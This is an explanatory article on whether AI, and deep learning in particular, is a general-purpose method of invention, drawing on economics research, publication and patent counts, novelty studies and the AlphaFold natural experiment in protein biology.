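# Is AI a general-purpose method of invention?

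## What it means to call AI a general-purpose method of invention

Most new technologies improve one product or do one job. A few, such as electricity, spread through the whole economy, and a few change how people invent things. A general-purpose method of invention would do both, as a research technique that gives many unrelated fields a new way to produce inventions. In 2019 three economists proposed that deep learning may be such a technique. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on data, so that they learn to predict or generate without hand-written rules.

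The proposal that AI may be a general-purpose method of invention comes from Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, a chapter in a volume from a 2017 National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They wrote when face recognition and the board game Go were the standard examples of what deep learning could do, so their argument is about prediction, not systems that write text or code. They presented the proposal as a possibility worth studying, not a forecast.

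### The two concepts

Economists usually call a technology general-purpose if it has uses across many sectors, prompts further innovation in the sectors that adopt it, and keeps improving rapidly. The chapter's example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied in 1990. Motors changed the technology and organisation of manufacturing, farming, retail and house building.

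These criteria reinforce each other. A factory owner who finds a new use for motors gives motor makers a reason to build better ones, and better motors make new uses possible in other sectors. But nobody involved collects the full gain from their own contribution, so Cockburn and colleagues expect too little investment in such technologies unless someone coordinates it.

The idea of a method of invention dates back at least to *Hybrid Corn*, in which Griliches (1957) called the technique for breeding hybrid seed "the invention of a method of inventing". He fitted growth curves to the spread of the seed in each state and district to study why farmers in some parts of the United States adopted it much earlier and faster than farmers in others.

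Farmers had long improved corn by saving seed from their best ears. A hybrid breeder instead starts by fertilising plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line is uniform. This makes the plants worse. In one long experiment described in *Breeding Diploid F1 Hybrid Potatoes for Propagation from Botanical Seed (TPS)*, yield had fallen by 75% after 20 generations. Crossing two different inbred lines brings the yield back, often to well above where it began, an effect known as hybrid vigour. Because weak inbred plants give little seed, early breeders used a double cross, in which they crossed line A with line B and line C with line D, then crossed the two vigorous offspring to get the seed they sold.

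This is a method for breeding corn varieties, not a variety itself. Breeders in Iowa and Texas can both follow it, starting with different lines, to produce corn suited to their own soils and climates. Hybrid entries in Iowa's corn yield contest rose from 1 in 1923 to 206 in 1927 and to more than 1,200 a decade later, according to *The Cornbelt's Last Open Pollinated Corn*.

Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, point out that the method produced nothing local farmers could plant until somebody built a breeding programme in their location. American breeders had probably tested 100,000 inbred lines by 1939, and only about 2.4% of them proved useful. Cockburn and colleagues similarly say that deep learning depends on large, detailed data about each field in which it is used.

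The success of hybrid corn is also less clear-cut than economists tend to suggest. *Genetic relatedness of previously Plant-Variety-Protected commercial maize inbreds* documents that American yields were roughly flat from 1866 to 1936 and rose steadily once hybrids took over. But Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* objects that money and researchers moved into hybrids and other breeding research effectively stopped. If so, the yield record shows that hybrids worked, but not how much better they were than the methods breeders gave up. Judging AI by its results in fields where funders have dropped the alternatives raises the same problem.

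An invention can have both a direct use and an effect on research, and Cockburn and colleagues use optical lenses to separate the two. Spectacles help people see better, which is valuable in itself. Microscopes and telescopes let scientists see things nobody had seen before, and whole fields of study followed. Only this effect on research makes lenses a method of invention.

Many research tools have no such effect. For example, a new material that makes a step in drug development more efficient saves money but doesn't change how researchers work. Cockburn and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a technology is general-purpose and whether it is a method of invention, and they sort four examples by the answers.

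| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots (such as Fanuc's R2000) | Sense-and-react robots (such as autonomous vehicles) |
| Method of invention | Fixed algorithms (such as those used in fMRI) | Deep learning |

Industrial robots repeat precisely programmed tasks in controlled settings, often inside cages on car assembly lines, and have few uses outside manufacturing. Robots that sense and react to their surroundings could be used in many more sectors, and the progress of autonomous vehicles led the economists to think this might happen. But these robots mostly do end-users' work rather than researchers' work. The chapter mentions exceptions such as space probes, which have been very important to planetary science.

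The algorithms that process functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of brain activity gave neuroscientists a new kind of experiment, so they count as a method of invention. But they follow fixed instructions and have little use outside their domain. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, is also a method of invention with a narrow use. It transformed biomedical research but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace.

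Cockburn and colleagues put deep learning in the last cell because many fields have problems of classification and prediction, and because it lets researchers start from large pools of unstructured data where they once needed small, well-described data sets. This placement is the hypothesis, not a finding, and they call their discussion up to that point "largely speculative".

### How a prediction becomes an invention

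A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable weights. During training, a program measures how far each output is from the right answer and changes the weights to shrink the gap. After enough examples, the network can often give good answers for cases outside its training data. This is useful to an inventor who has a long list of things to try, most of which will fail, and can try only a few.

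Drug discovery fits this description well. The chapter's main example is Atomwise, a start-up that uses neural networks to predict which molecules will be biologically active and so might work as drugs or insecticides. Atomwise reported that, in its own comparison, its networks far outperformed docking, the conventional approach, in which software estimates how well a molecule fits its target. No drug found with these new approaches had reached the market when the chapter appeared.

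Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 molecules, of which 10 work, and money for 100 tests. If it picks molecules at random, it finds 100 × 10/10,000 = 0.1 working molecules on average, so about nine laboratories in ten would find nothing. Now suppose a model ranks the molecules and places 4 of the working ones in its top 100. Testing those 100 finds 4 working molecules, 40 times the random average. A laboratory that picked at random would need about 4,000 tests to find 4 on average.

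Of the model's top 100 suggestions, 96 fail, and it misses more than half of the molecules that work. It is still very useful because the alternative is so poor.

It is less clear that this laboratory has a new method of invention. It does the same work as before but chooses better which molecules to test, and by the chapter's own definitions that could be only a gain in efficiency. Cockburn and colleagues expect deep learning to automate discovery, as in this example, but also to open up problems that researchers could not feasibly tackle before. A determined company could test all 10,000 molecules by hand, but *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) describes choosing a drug molecule from billions of possibilities. No company could test them all, so prediction makes possible a kind of search that did not exist before.

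Oettl, an economist at Georgia Tech, places this choice third in a sequence of four stages. Researchers decide which disease target to pursue, think of a mechanism for acting on it, find a molecule, and then run clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Ranking molecules better does not by itself shorten the trials. The trials are a bottleneck, meaning a step that AI does not speed up and that limits the speed of the whole process.

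### Three premises

The full claim about AI and innovation is that AI is general, that it changes how researchers work, and that it therefore changes the pace of innovation. Different facts would count against each of these premises, though people often argue for all three at once.

AI's generality would be doubtful if it stayed within a few data-rich fields, if it stopped improving, or if the fields that adopted it produced no further innovations of their own. Cockburn and colleagues test whether AI is general by counting papers and patents, and they say the counts support at least one of their hypotheses but not all of them. A rising number of AI papers in radiology shows that radiologists use AI, but not whether it has changed how they do research.

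The premise that AI changes the method of research would be weaker if researchers were asking the same questions and running the same kinds of experiment as before, only with some steps cheaper. Testing it requires close study of what laboratories do once they have a tool such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The premise about pace can fail even if the other two hold. Every laboratory might adopt AI and reorganise its work around it, yet the number of useful new drugs and materials each year could stay flat because trials and factories move no faster than before. Economists use models of research to estimate how much such bottlenecks matter. The pace can also change when a method isn't general, as it did when hybrid corn raised yields in a single sector.

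Another doubt concerns what should count as innovation. In *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, a response published with the chapter, University of Toronto economist Matthew Mitchell (2019) asks whether AI might be a very efficient technology of imitation. He describes machine learning as a sophisticated sort of mimicking, which finds what works by some criterion and exploits it. His example is the news aggregator, which uses machine learning to match readers with stories. Readers get something new and valuable, but some news sites say that the aggregator infringes their copyright. Mitchell considers the aggregator both innovation and imitation.

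This makes the premise about pace harder to test, since a count of new products may include many cheap copies. Mitchell was concerned with the law. Strong patents and copyrights are often less necessary when a technology makes inventing cheaper, because inventors have smaller costs to recover, and usually more necessary when it makes copying cheaper. Patent offices also have to judge whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and it is unclear how that test applies if a machine did the inventing.

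### What the chapter predicted

If deep learning is a general-purpose method of invention, Cockburn and colleagues would also expect capital to replace research labour, with research organisations spending more on AI and less on highly skilled staff. Much research is a search in which every extra trial takes hours of skilled labour. A trained network is expensive to build but cheap to apply to one more candidate, so organisations have a reason to make this switch.

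This also leads to the expectation that if people can get new findings from data and a good algorithm, fewer will spend years becoming specialists. That would let newcomers into some fields, at least where the data and algorithms are free. But it could leave too few people with the depth of knowledge that breakthroughs at the frontier require. According to the chapter, replacing skilled staff on a large scale could "break science" in some fields by removing the career ladder that makes long training worthwhile.

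They also expect prediction to replace some causal theory. Scientists have generally looked for a small number of causes behind what they observe, whereas a network can predict well without identifying any. The chapter imagines a network, trained on X-ray diffraction data, that finds the double helix quickly and at very low cost. Somebody with a wide knowledge of biology would probably still have to notice that the structure suggests a mechanism for heredity, which is why the discovery mattered so much. This example assumes a system that only outputs a structure. The assumption was fair in 2017 but is much weaker for the systems of 2026, which can also reason about a result in words.

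The last prediction is that companies would compete to control data. Cockburn and colleagues reasoned that the basic algorithms were public, while the data could be private. A company that entered a field early would use its data to improve its product, attract more customers and so collect more data. Mitchell compares this to a hammer that needs nails and also produces them. Cockburn and colleagues worried that rivals would then be shut out and that data would end up in separate private stores that no researcher could combine, so they favour policies that encourage data sharing.

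In 2026 the discussion of what drives progress at the leading AI developers centred on a different resource, computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses its allocation of computing power to track the resources behind more capable models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on labour, human or AI, and on the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, but not on data.

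Data still matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on different combinations of public data sets and public model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that better data may help less in large models, and that better designs may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible. The gains from data came from collecting and filtering text more skilfully. Because the data sets were public, the results show that good data is valuable without showing that anyone has exclusive control of it.

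So the chapter may have overstated the importance of controlling data, and understated that of computing power, for the companies that build the most capable models. But its prediction was mostly about the fields where people apply AI, and its examples were search, autonomous driving and cytology (the study of cells). Evidence about how developers build their models has little bearing on those fields. A drug company that holds decades of unpublished test results may well have an advantage that its rivals cannot match by adding computing power.

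## How widely AI has spread through research

If deep learning is a general-purpose method of invention, researchers in many unrelated fields should be using it, and their number should grow each year. Cockburn and colleagues looked for this pattern in the counts, texts and citations of papers and patents.

### The 2019 counts

Researchers searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for journal articles and books that matched a list of AI keywords, and sorted the results into three areas. Learning covers neural networks and other systems that improve from data. Robotics covers systems that sense their surroundings and respond to them. Symbolic systems, the most successful approach in AI's early years, manipulate symbols using logical rules written by people. The sample had 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015. About 61% were on learning, 22% on robotics and 12% on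 symbolic systems, and the rest were on AI in general.

In this data, an application paper is an AI paper published outside computer science. The number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated, while application papers rose steeply from 2009. By 2015, nearly two thirds of AI papers were application papers. Application papers on learning more than doubled in seven years and made up just under half of all AI papers. Those on robotics also rose, but less steeply and for a shorter time. The timing fits the argument, because deep learning began to perform surprisingly well at about the same time.

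The two-thirds figure may be too high. The sample covers journal articles and books, so it mostly misses conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. AI research within computer science may therefore have grown more than the sample suggests. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) searched a different index, Scopus, with a much longer keyword list and put 57% of AI papers from 2000 to 2024 in computer science, compared with 44% in the 2019 sample.

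The patent evidence was weaker. Cockburn and colleagues found 13,615 AI patents granted in the United States from 1990 to 2014. Robotics made up 40% of them, symbolic systems 29% and learning 28%, and robotics still led at the end of the period. Learning patents accelerated in the last few years. Patent offices take years to examine applications, so a surge that began in 2009 would not fully show by 2014. But 77% of the patents were in computing categories, so on this measure AI had not spread far.

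### What the keywords caught

The sorting depends on which keywords are assigned to each area, and some assignments look odd now. "Computer vision" counted as robotics, and "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition" counted as symbolic systems, though deep learning later became the main method in both vision and language. A paper on finding tumours in scans with computer vision could therefore count as robotics even if it relied entirely on a neural network. If the paper also mentioned deep learning, it matched two areas and the economists dropped it. They dropped only about 2,300 papers this way, but those include the cases in which learning was entering another area.

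Other keywords inflated the count of learning papers. The list for learning included "decision-making", a common phrase in papers that have nothing to do with AI. It also included "logic theorist", the name of a 1950s program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols. In 2004–2006, economics had 292 papers classed as learning, 10 as robotics and 8 as symbolic systems. Economists were not using neural networks on nearly that scale, so some of the learning papers were probably about how people make decisions.

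Cockburn and colleagues tried other keyword lists and got much the same set of papers. This supports their selection of AI papers, but gives less support to how they divided those papers among the three areas. The learning area is also much broader than deep learning, since it includes any paper that mentions machine learning. Its growth is therefore only indirect evidence about deep learning, the technology in the hypothesis.

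### Learning against robotics

The economists also compared the number of papers in each field between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015. They point to medicine, radiology and economics, where the number of papers on learning grew much more than the number in the other two areas. Adding up their figures for all the named fields outside computer science gives a more mixed result.

| Field | Learning papers | Growth | Robotics papers | Growth |
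|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258 to 600 | 133% | 33 to 65 | 97% |
| Economics | 292 to 423 | 45% | 10 to 12 | 20% |
| Physics | 343 to 388 | 13% | 52 to 122 | 135% |
| Medicine | 231 to 516 | 123% | 69 to 83 | 20% |
| Chemistry | 325 to 490 | 51% | 24 to 92 | 283% |
| Mathematics | 417 to 414 | −1% | 45 to 80 | 78% |
| Materials science | 209 to 429 | 105% | 36 to 225 | 525% |
| Neurology | 271 to 970 | 258% | 31 to 139 | 348% |
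| Energy | 172 to 272 | 58% | 6 to 18 | 200% |
| Radiology | 94 to 186 | 98% | 47 to 25 | −47% |
| **Ten fields together** | **2,612 to 4,688** | **79%** | **353 to 861** | **144%** |
| Telecommunications | 291 to 404 | 39% | 653 to 401 | −39% |
| **With telecommunications** | **2,903 to 5,092** | **75%** | **1,006 to 1,262** | **25%** |

Learning gained about four times as many papers as robotics in the ten fields, but robotics grew faster from a small base, both overall and in six of the ten fields. If symbolic systems are included, learning's share of the papers in these fields rose only from 73% to 74%.

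Robotics' lead in growth depends on which fields are counted. Materials science alone supplied more than a third of the extra robotics papers, and adding telecommunications reverses the ranking. "Sensor networks" was a robotics keyword, so many of the telecommunications papers were probably about sensor networks, not robots. The comparison also leaves out application papers in fields the economists did not name, which make up about a fifth of their sample.

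These figures are good evidence that learning was general, since it had more papers than robotics in all ten fields in both periods, but they are poor evidence that only learning was general. Some of the growth in robotics may also have been deep learning, because computer vision was counted as robotics, and the two can't be separated using the published counts.

Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, divided patents filed around the world from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots that follow programmed rules, and robots with AI built in. They counted filings that protect the same invention in several countries as one patent family, and found 50,733 families for traditional robots and 7,626 for AI-enhanced ones. Patents on traditional robots grew gradually, while those on AI-enhanced robots were few and volatile until about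 2010 and then rose steeply. The AI terms in robot patents were most often about learning and intelligence.

Machine learning seems to have spread into robotics, which makes it harder to treat the two as rivals. The category of AI-enhanced robots is imperfect, since one of its search terms was "control theory", a branch of engineering much older than machine learning. The spread also varied by country. Guidetti and colleagues found that patents in core AI and in AI-enhanced robots followed a common long-run trend in China, but that the connection was weaker in the United States.

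### Other tests of generality

In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) identified deep learning papers without a fixed keyword list. They took the abstracts of about 134,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv and used an algorithm to find groups of words that tend to occur together. Two of the groups contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning", and they counted papers that scored highly on either group as deep learning. Computer vision was one of the main areas where researchers used deep learning, and Klinger et al. noted that the 2019 chapter had classified computer vision differently.

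They then tested deep learning against the three usual criteria for a general-purpose technology. Its share of papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, which they took as a sign of rapid improvement. The share rose in virtually every subject they examined, which they took as a sign of breadth. They used citations to measure follow-on innovation, and deep learning papers were over-represented among the most-cited quarter in most subjects.

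Deep learning passed all three tests, but the tests were fairly easy. Every subject was a branch of computer science or machine learning, so "new fields" included robotics but not chemistry. A rising number of papers can also reflect fashion instead of improvement, and Klinger and colleagues accept that citations may show only that a paper attracted attention.

Patents allow a broader test, but first somebody has to decide what an AI patent is. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared four definitions on United States patents granted from 1990 to 2019:

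- The 2019 chapter's own keywords, applied to the full text of patents, found 67,187.
- A method from the World Intellectual Property Organization, which combines keywords with patent categories, found 158,652.
- Counting every patent that cites an AI research paper gave 178,004.
- A machine learning classifier from the United States patent office found 595,047.

Only 10,859 patents, less than 2% of the total, counted as AI under all four definitions. Depending on the definition, AI accounted for 3% to 17% of the patents granted in 2019. Growth sped up in the last few years under two of the definitions and slowed under the other two.

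To measure generality, Hötte and colleagues looked at which technology classes cite AI patents. If *s* is the share of citations that come from a given class, leaving out citations from within a patent's own class, then

generality = 1 − (the sum of *s*² over all classes).

The index would be 1 − 1² = 0 if every citation came from one class, and 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75 if citations came equally from four classes. The chapter's keywords, which produce the smallest and most selective set of patents, make AI look most general, with a score of 0.76. The patent office's classifier produces the lowest score, 0.68.

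AI scores well on this measure but does not stand out. The average AI patent was cited from more classes than the average patent, but the index for all United States patents together was higher than for any of the four AI sets. Patents in genetic engineering and climate technology also scored highly, and AI patenting did not grow significantly faster than patenting in other candidate general-purpose technologies. The results are consistent with AI being general, but they would support a similar claim about several other technologies.

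A third approach is to look at who files AI patents. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, studied organisations that applied for them from 2000 to 2016. The working paper behind the article, *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (2024), covers 23,915 applicants and about 100,000 inventions. Companies in the core computing and communications industries filed around half of AI patents in the early 2000s and about 35% by the mid-2010s. The share from service industries outside that core rose from about 12% to 36%. This suggests that AI was spreading beyond computing and communications, although the data show the applicant's industry, not where the invention was used. Part of the shift came from universities, which count as a service industry.

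Damioli and colleagues also tested whether AI prompts further innovation. Applicants filed an average of 24.4 non-AI patents in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after it, an increase of 79%. The typical three-year increase across the whole sample was 5.9%. This is one of the few direct attempts to test the criterion, but it has no control group. A company that is hiring more researchers would probably file more patents of every kind, so that expansion may explain both its first AI patent and the increase in its other patents. About four fifths of the increase came from the tenth of applicants that had already been patenting the most.

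The working paper concluded that AI may be starting a new technological paradigm, meaning a new dominant set of core technologies and methods. The published abstract adds the weaker possibility that AI is a radical change within the existing paradigm of information technology. This weaker claim seems easier to defend with data that end in 2016. More recent patents also suggest that AI is spreading broadly. MLex's *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach* summarises a World Intellectual Property Organization report that found patenting of generative AI, which produces text and images, expanded rapidly across countries and industries within two years.

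### Why estimates of adoption differ so much

Bianchini and colleagues found AI in 19% of the most-cited 1% of papers published from 2017 to 2024. Hao and colleagues classed only 0.75% of natural-science papers since 1980 as AI-augmented. Both figures can be right, because most of the years since 1980 came before deep learning was useful, and natural science excludes computer science, where AI is most common. Highly cited papers are also unusual, so the 19% is weak evidence of how common AI is in the average paper.

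The definitions also differ. Bianchini and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords for 203 terms, including "image processing", "genetic algorithm" and "virtual reality". "Image processing" alone matched more than half a million of their 5.2 million AI papers. They report that narrower lists do not change their main results, which concern the combination of AI with supercomputing, but such lists would surely lower the 19% figure.

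The trend in AI papers is more informative than the level. Their number rose from roughly 40,000 in 2000 to more than 600,000 in 2024. It grew by over 8% a year in every discipline, a rate that increases output more than sixfold in 24 years. This is consistent with the rapid adoption that Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier found in 2022.

Even a broad keyword list misses many AI papers, because authors don't always mention AI in an abstract. Bianchini and colleagues checked this on more than 120,000 papers whose authors had thanked a supercomputing facility, comparing a keyword search with a language model's reading of the full texts. The keyword search found 62% of the papers the model identified as AI-related. It missed 5,312 and wrongly flagged 2,254, so it undercounted overall. The 62% figure could be quite different for papers that did not need a supercomputer.

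Full texts can be used to identify AI use only if authors report it. A chemist who asks a chatbot to write analysis code may not mention it in the paper, and no classifier can detect that use from the text. This problem matters more now than in 2015, when researchers who used a neural network generally built it themselves and described it in the methods section.

Keyword searches can similarly miss AI use in mathematics, the only one of the ten fields in the 2019 data where learning papers declined. They find papers about AI methods, but not always papers whose authors used AI as a tool. A paper that proves a theorem about prime numbers would not normally have "neural network" in its title, even if AI found the proof.

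Asking authors to disclose their use of AI would reveal some of these cases, but probably not all, because some authors won't disclose it.

There is strong evidence that researchers in many unrelated fields use AI, though the exact numbers are uncertain. But counting the papers that used AI doesn't show how it was used. A mathematician who used AI to tidy the English in a finished paper would count the same as one who got the central idea of a proof from it, even though only the second found the result in a new way.

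## Whether AI changes how research is done

It is hard to directly observe whether AI opens up new questions or only makes existing work easier, so researchers have mostly compared AI papers with other papers to see which are more original.

### Measuring originality

The usual measure is recombinant novelty, or how unusual a paper's combination of earlier knowledge is. It is based on the assumptions that most new ideas combine old ones and that the journals a paper cites roughly show what its authors combined. Many papers cite both neuroscience and psychiatry journals, so this pair would add little or nothing to a paper's score. Citing a psychiatry journal and a soil science journal would probably add a lot.

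Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper in their data had cited together. To rule out accidents, they also required later papers to use the pair at least five times within three years. They gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. To estimate the distance, they looked at which other journals papers usually cite with each of the two, and calculated a similarity *c* that runs from 0 (no journals in common) to 1 (the same journals in the same proportions). Then

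novelty = log(1 + the sum of (1 − *c*) over all new pairs).

Suppose a paper has one new pair from neighbouring fields (*c* = 0.9) and one from distant fields (*c* = 0.2). The sum is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, nearly all of it from the distant pair.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) used a looser version that rewards rare pairs as well as new ones, and recorded whether each paper ranked in the top tenth of its field. It also counted a paper as introducing a new concept if the paper's title or abstract contained a noun phrase that nobody had used before and that at least one later paper reused.

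Neither version of recombinant novelty measures whether a paper's question is new. A biologist can ask a new question while citing only the journals biologists always cite.

### Three comparisons of AI papers with other papers

Bianchini and colleagues studied health science journals, while Ding and colleagues compared AI papers from all fields with a random sample of other papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied six natural sciences. They measured the range of topics that AI papers cover together, rather than how novel each paper is.

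| | Papers compared | Originality or breadth of AI papers | Citations to AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchini and colleagues | 356,037 health papers from 2001–2015, of which 4,560 used neural networks | 18.6% less recombinant novelty within the health sciences; no clear difference across all sciences | 10% more on average, with 20% more variation |
| Ding and colleagues | 1,127,716 papers from 2004–2024, of which 697,551 used AI | 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for recombinant novelty; 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase | 8.9 points more likely to be in the top tenth after three years |
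| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million papers from 1980–2025, of which 310,957 used AI | 4.63% less topical ground | About twice as many per year |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the first two rows probably comes from references to computer science. In the health data, 36% of neural network papers cited a new pair of journals, compared with 30% of other papers. When Bianchini and colleagues ignored computer science journals, the figures were 32% and 30%. When they counted only pairs of health journals, the figures were 21% and 24%. Only this last gap remained statistically significant after they adjusted for things like the length of the reference list and the number of authors.

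So the neural network papers looked original mainly because they cited computer science. Ding and colleagues accept that their own result may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical" for the same reason. A biologist who uses an image-recognition network has to cite its developers, which puts an unusual pair of journals in the paper's references even if the biologist is counting cells exactly as before. Ding and colleagues did not repeat their analysis without computer science references, so nobody knows how much of the 16.1 points would remain.

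Their results for different kinds of AI use are more informative. Papers that applied an existing model were 19.1 points more likely than non-AI papers to reach the top tenth for recombinant novelty, but only 2.3 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. For papers that modified a model for a problem in their field, the figures were 12.0 and 10.2 points. Applying an existing model seems to change what researchers cite more than what they say, while modifying one seems to have a somewhat larger effect on what they say. Even this is uncertain, because researchers who modify a model often name it, and the name may count as a new phrase.

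The result on new phrases also depends on the adjustments. Before Ding and colleagues adjusted for field, year and text length, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6% versus 22.4%).

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, republished the health results and proposed calling AI an "emerging general method of invention". They avoided "general-purpose" partly because neural network papers were still a tiny share of research (0.3% of life science and biomedicine papers in 2018) and partly because they doubted that AI was a general-purpose technology. They called it a method of invention because of its potential impact on the fields that use it.

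Their findings don't fit well with calling AI a "method of invention". They concluded that health researchers were mostly using neural networks to go deeper into established lines of work, which sounds more like a better instrument than a new way of inventing. The extra citations don't change this, since they may reflect only attention. But the data end in 2015, when deep learning had only just begun to spread, so the findings are better evidence about early neural networks than about later systems.

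### How science can narrow while papers become more novel

Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew samples of papers, found the average position of each sample, and measured the distance from that position to the farthest paper in the sample. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for samples of AI papers than for samples of other papers.

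Their abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics scientists study. But the figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Since AI papers are less than 1% of the total, the rest could cover as wide a range of topics as before. The measure also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, although Hao and colleagues also found AI papers more concentrated when they used a second measure based on the whole distribution.

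Of the explanations examined for why AI papers cluster, the availability of data mattered most. The popularity of a topic and its funding made almost no difference. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many teams work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

Individual papers can become more novel even as research as a whole covers fewer topics. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different disease. Five of them adopt image recognition and switch to a disease that one of the other five already studies, because it has a large public archive of scans. All five now cite computer vision journals alongside medical ones, which is an unusual combination, so their papers score highly for recombinant novelty. But topical breadth falls, because the ten laboratories together now study only five diseases.

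AI papers also had smaller teams. They averaged 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap was smaller for established scientists (3.58 against 4.01). The smaller teams fit the 2019 prediction that capital would replace research labour, but they could also be smaller because computational studies need fewer people than laboratory studies, with or without AI. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders sooner, after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7, so AI had not obviously blocked their careers.

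The largest numbers in the study are for individual scientists. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This does not show that taking up AI will triple a scientist's output, because adopters may have had more money, better data or more ambition to begin with. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as adopters. If each paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having at least one AI paper, compared with 3% for a scientist with 3 papers.

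Hao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. But these scientists can still differ in ways that affect both their output and their interest in AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

AlphaFold's arrival is a better test because it was sudden and gave researchers new information about some proteins but not others. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its developer, Google DeepMind, released about 365,000 predicted shapes for free in July 2021, and more than 200 million were available a year later.

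Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved with those still unsolved. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the solved proteins but were often the first structural information anyone had on the unsolved ones. If AlphaFold affected research, work on unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than work on solved ones.

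They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, using a database in which expert curators link papers to the proteins they are about. They left out papers on determining structures, since they wanted to know what other biologists did. Solved proteins had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average, so comparing the number of extra papers would have made little sense. They compared growth rates instead. If *U* is the number of papers on unsolved proteins and *S* the number on solved ones, then

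relative increase = (*U* after ÷ *U* before) ÷ (*S* after ÷ *S* before) − 1.

For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132, the increase for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones would be 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 20%.

Before 2021, research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the unsolved group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved group, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. The increase appeared in papers on what proteins do, how they interact and how they relate to disease. It was smaller, at 7% to 17%, when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a laboratory had solved a loosely similar one.

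These figures are relative, so they show a change in the direction of research, not an increase in the total amount. By 2024 only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold, although the rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones. That is oddly low, because if AlphaFold caused a 35% increase, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not exist without it. Either most of the researchers who benefited did not cite it, as Hill and Stein suspect, or they benefited indirectly, or something else contributed. AlphaFold is still the most likely main cause, given the timing and the higher citation rate for unsolved proteins.

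One of their examples shows how a prediction can lead to a new question. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found that a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, was essential for fertilisation, but her team did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the hypothesis. Without the prediction, they would have had little reason to try those experiments.

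### What happened in the laboratories

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release, structural biologists deposited new experimental structures at about the same rate as before and published them in leading journals about as often. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study period used data collected after the release, so the researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

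One explanation is that experts prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do. Another is that predictions are not good enough to replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know its shape when a drug is attached.

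Researchers did change how they solved protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern the rays make. This is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they could use this technique only if a laboratory had already solved a similar protein's structure, but now they can start from a predicted one.

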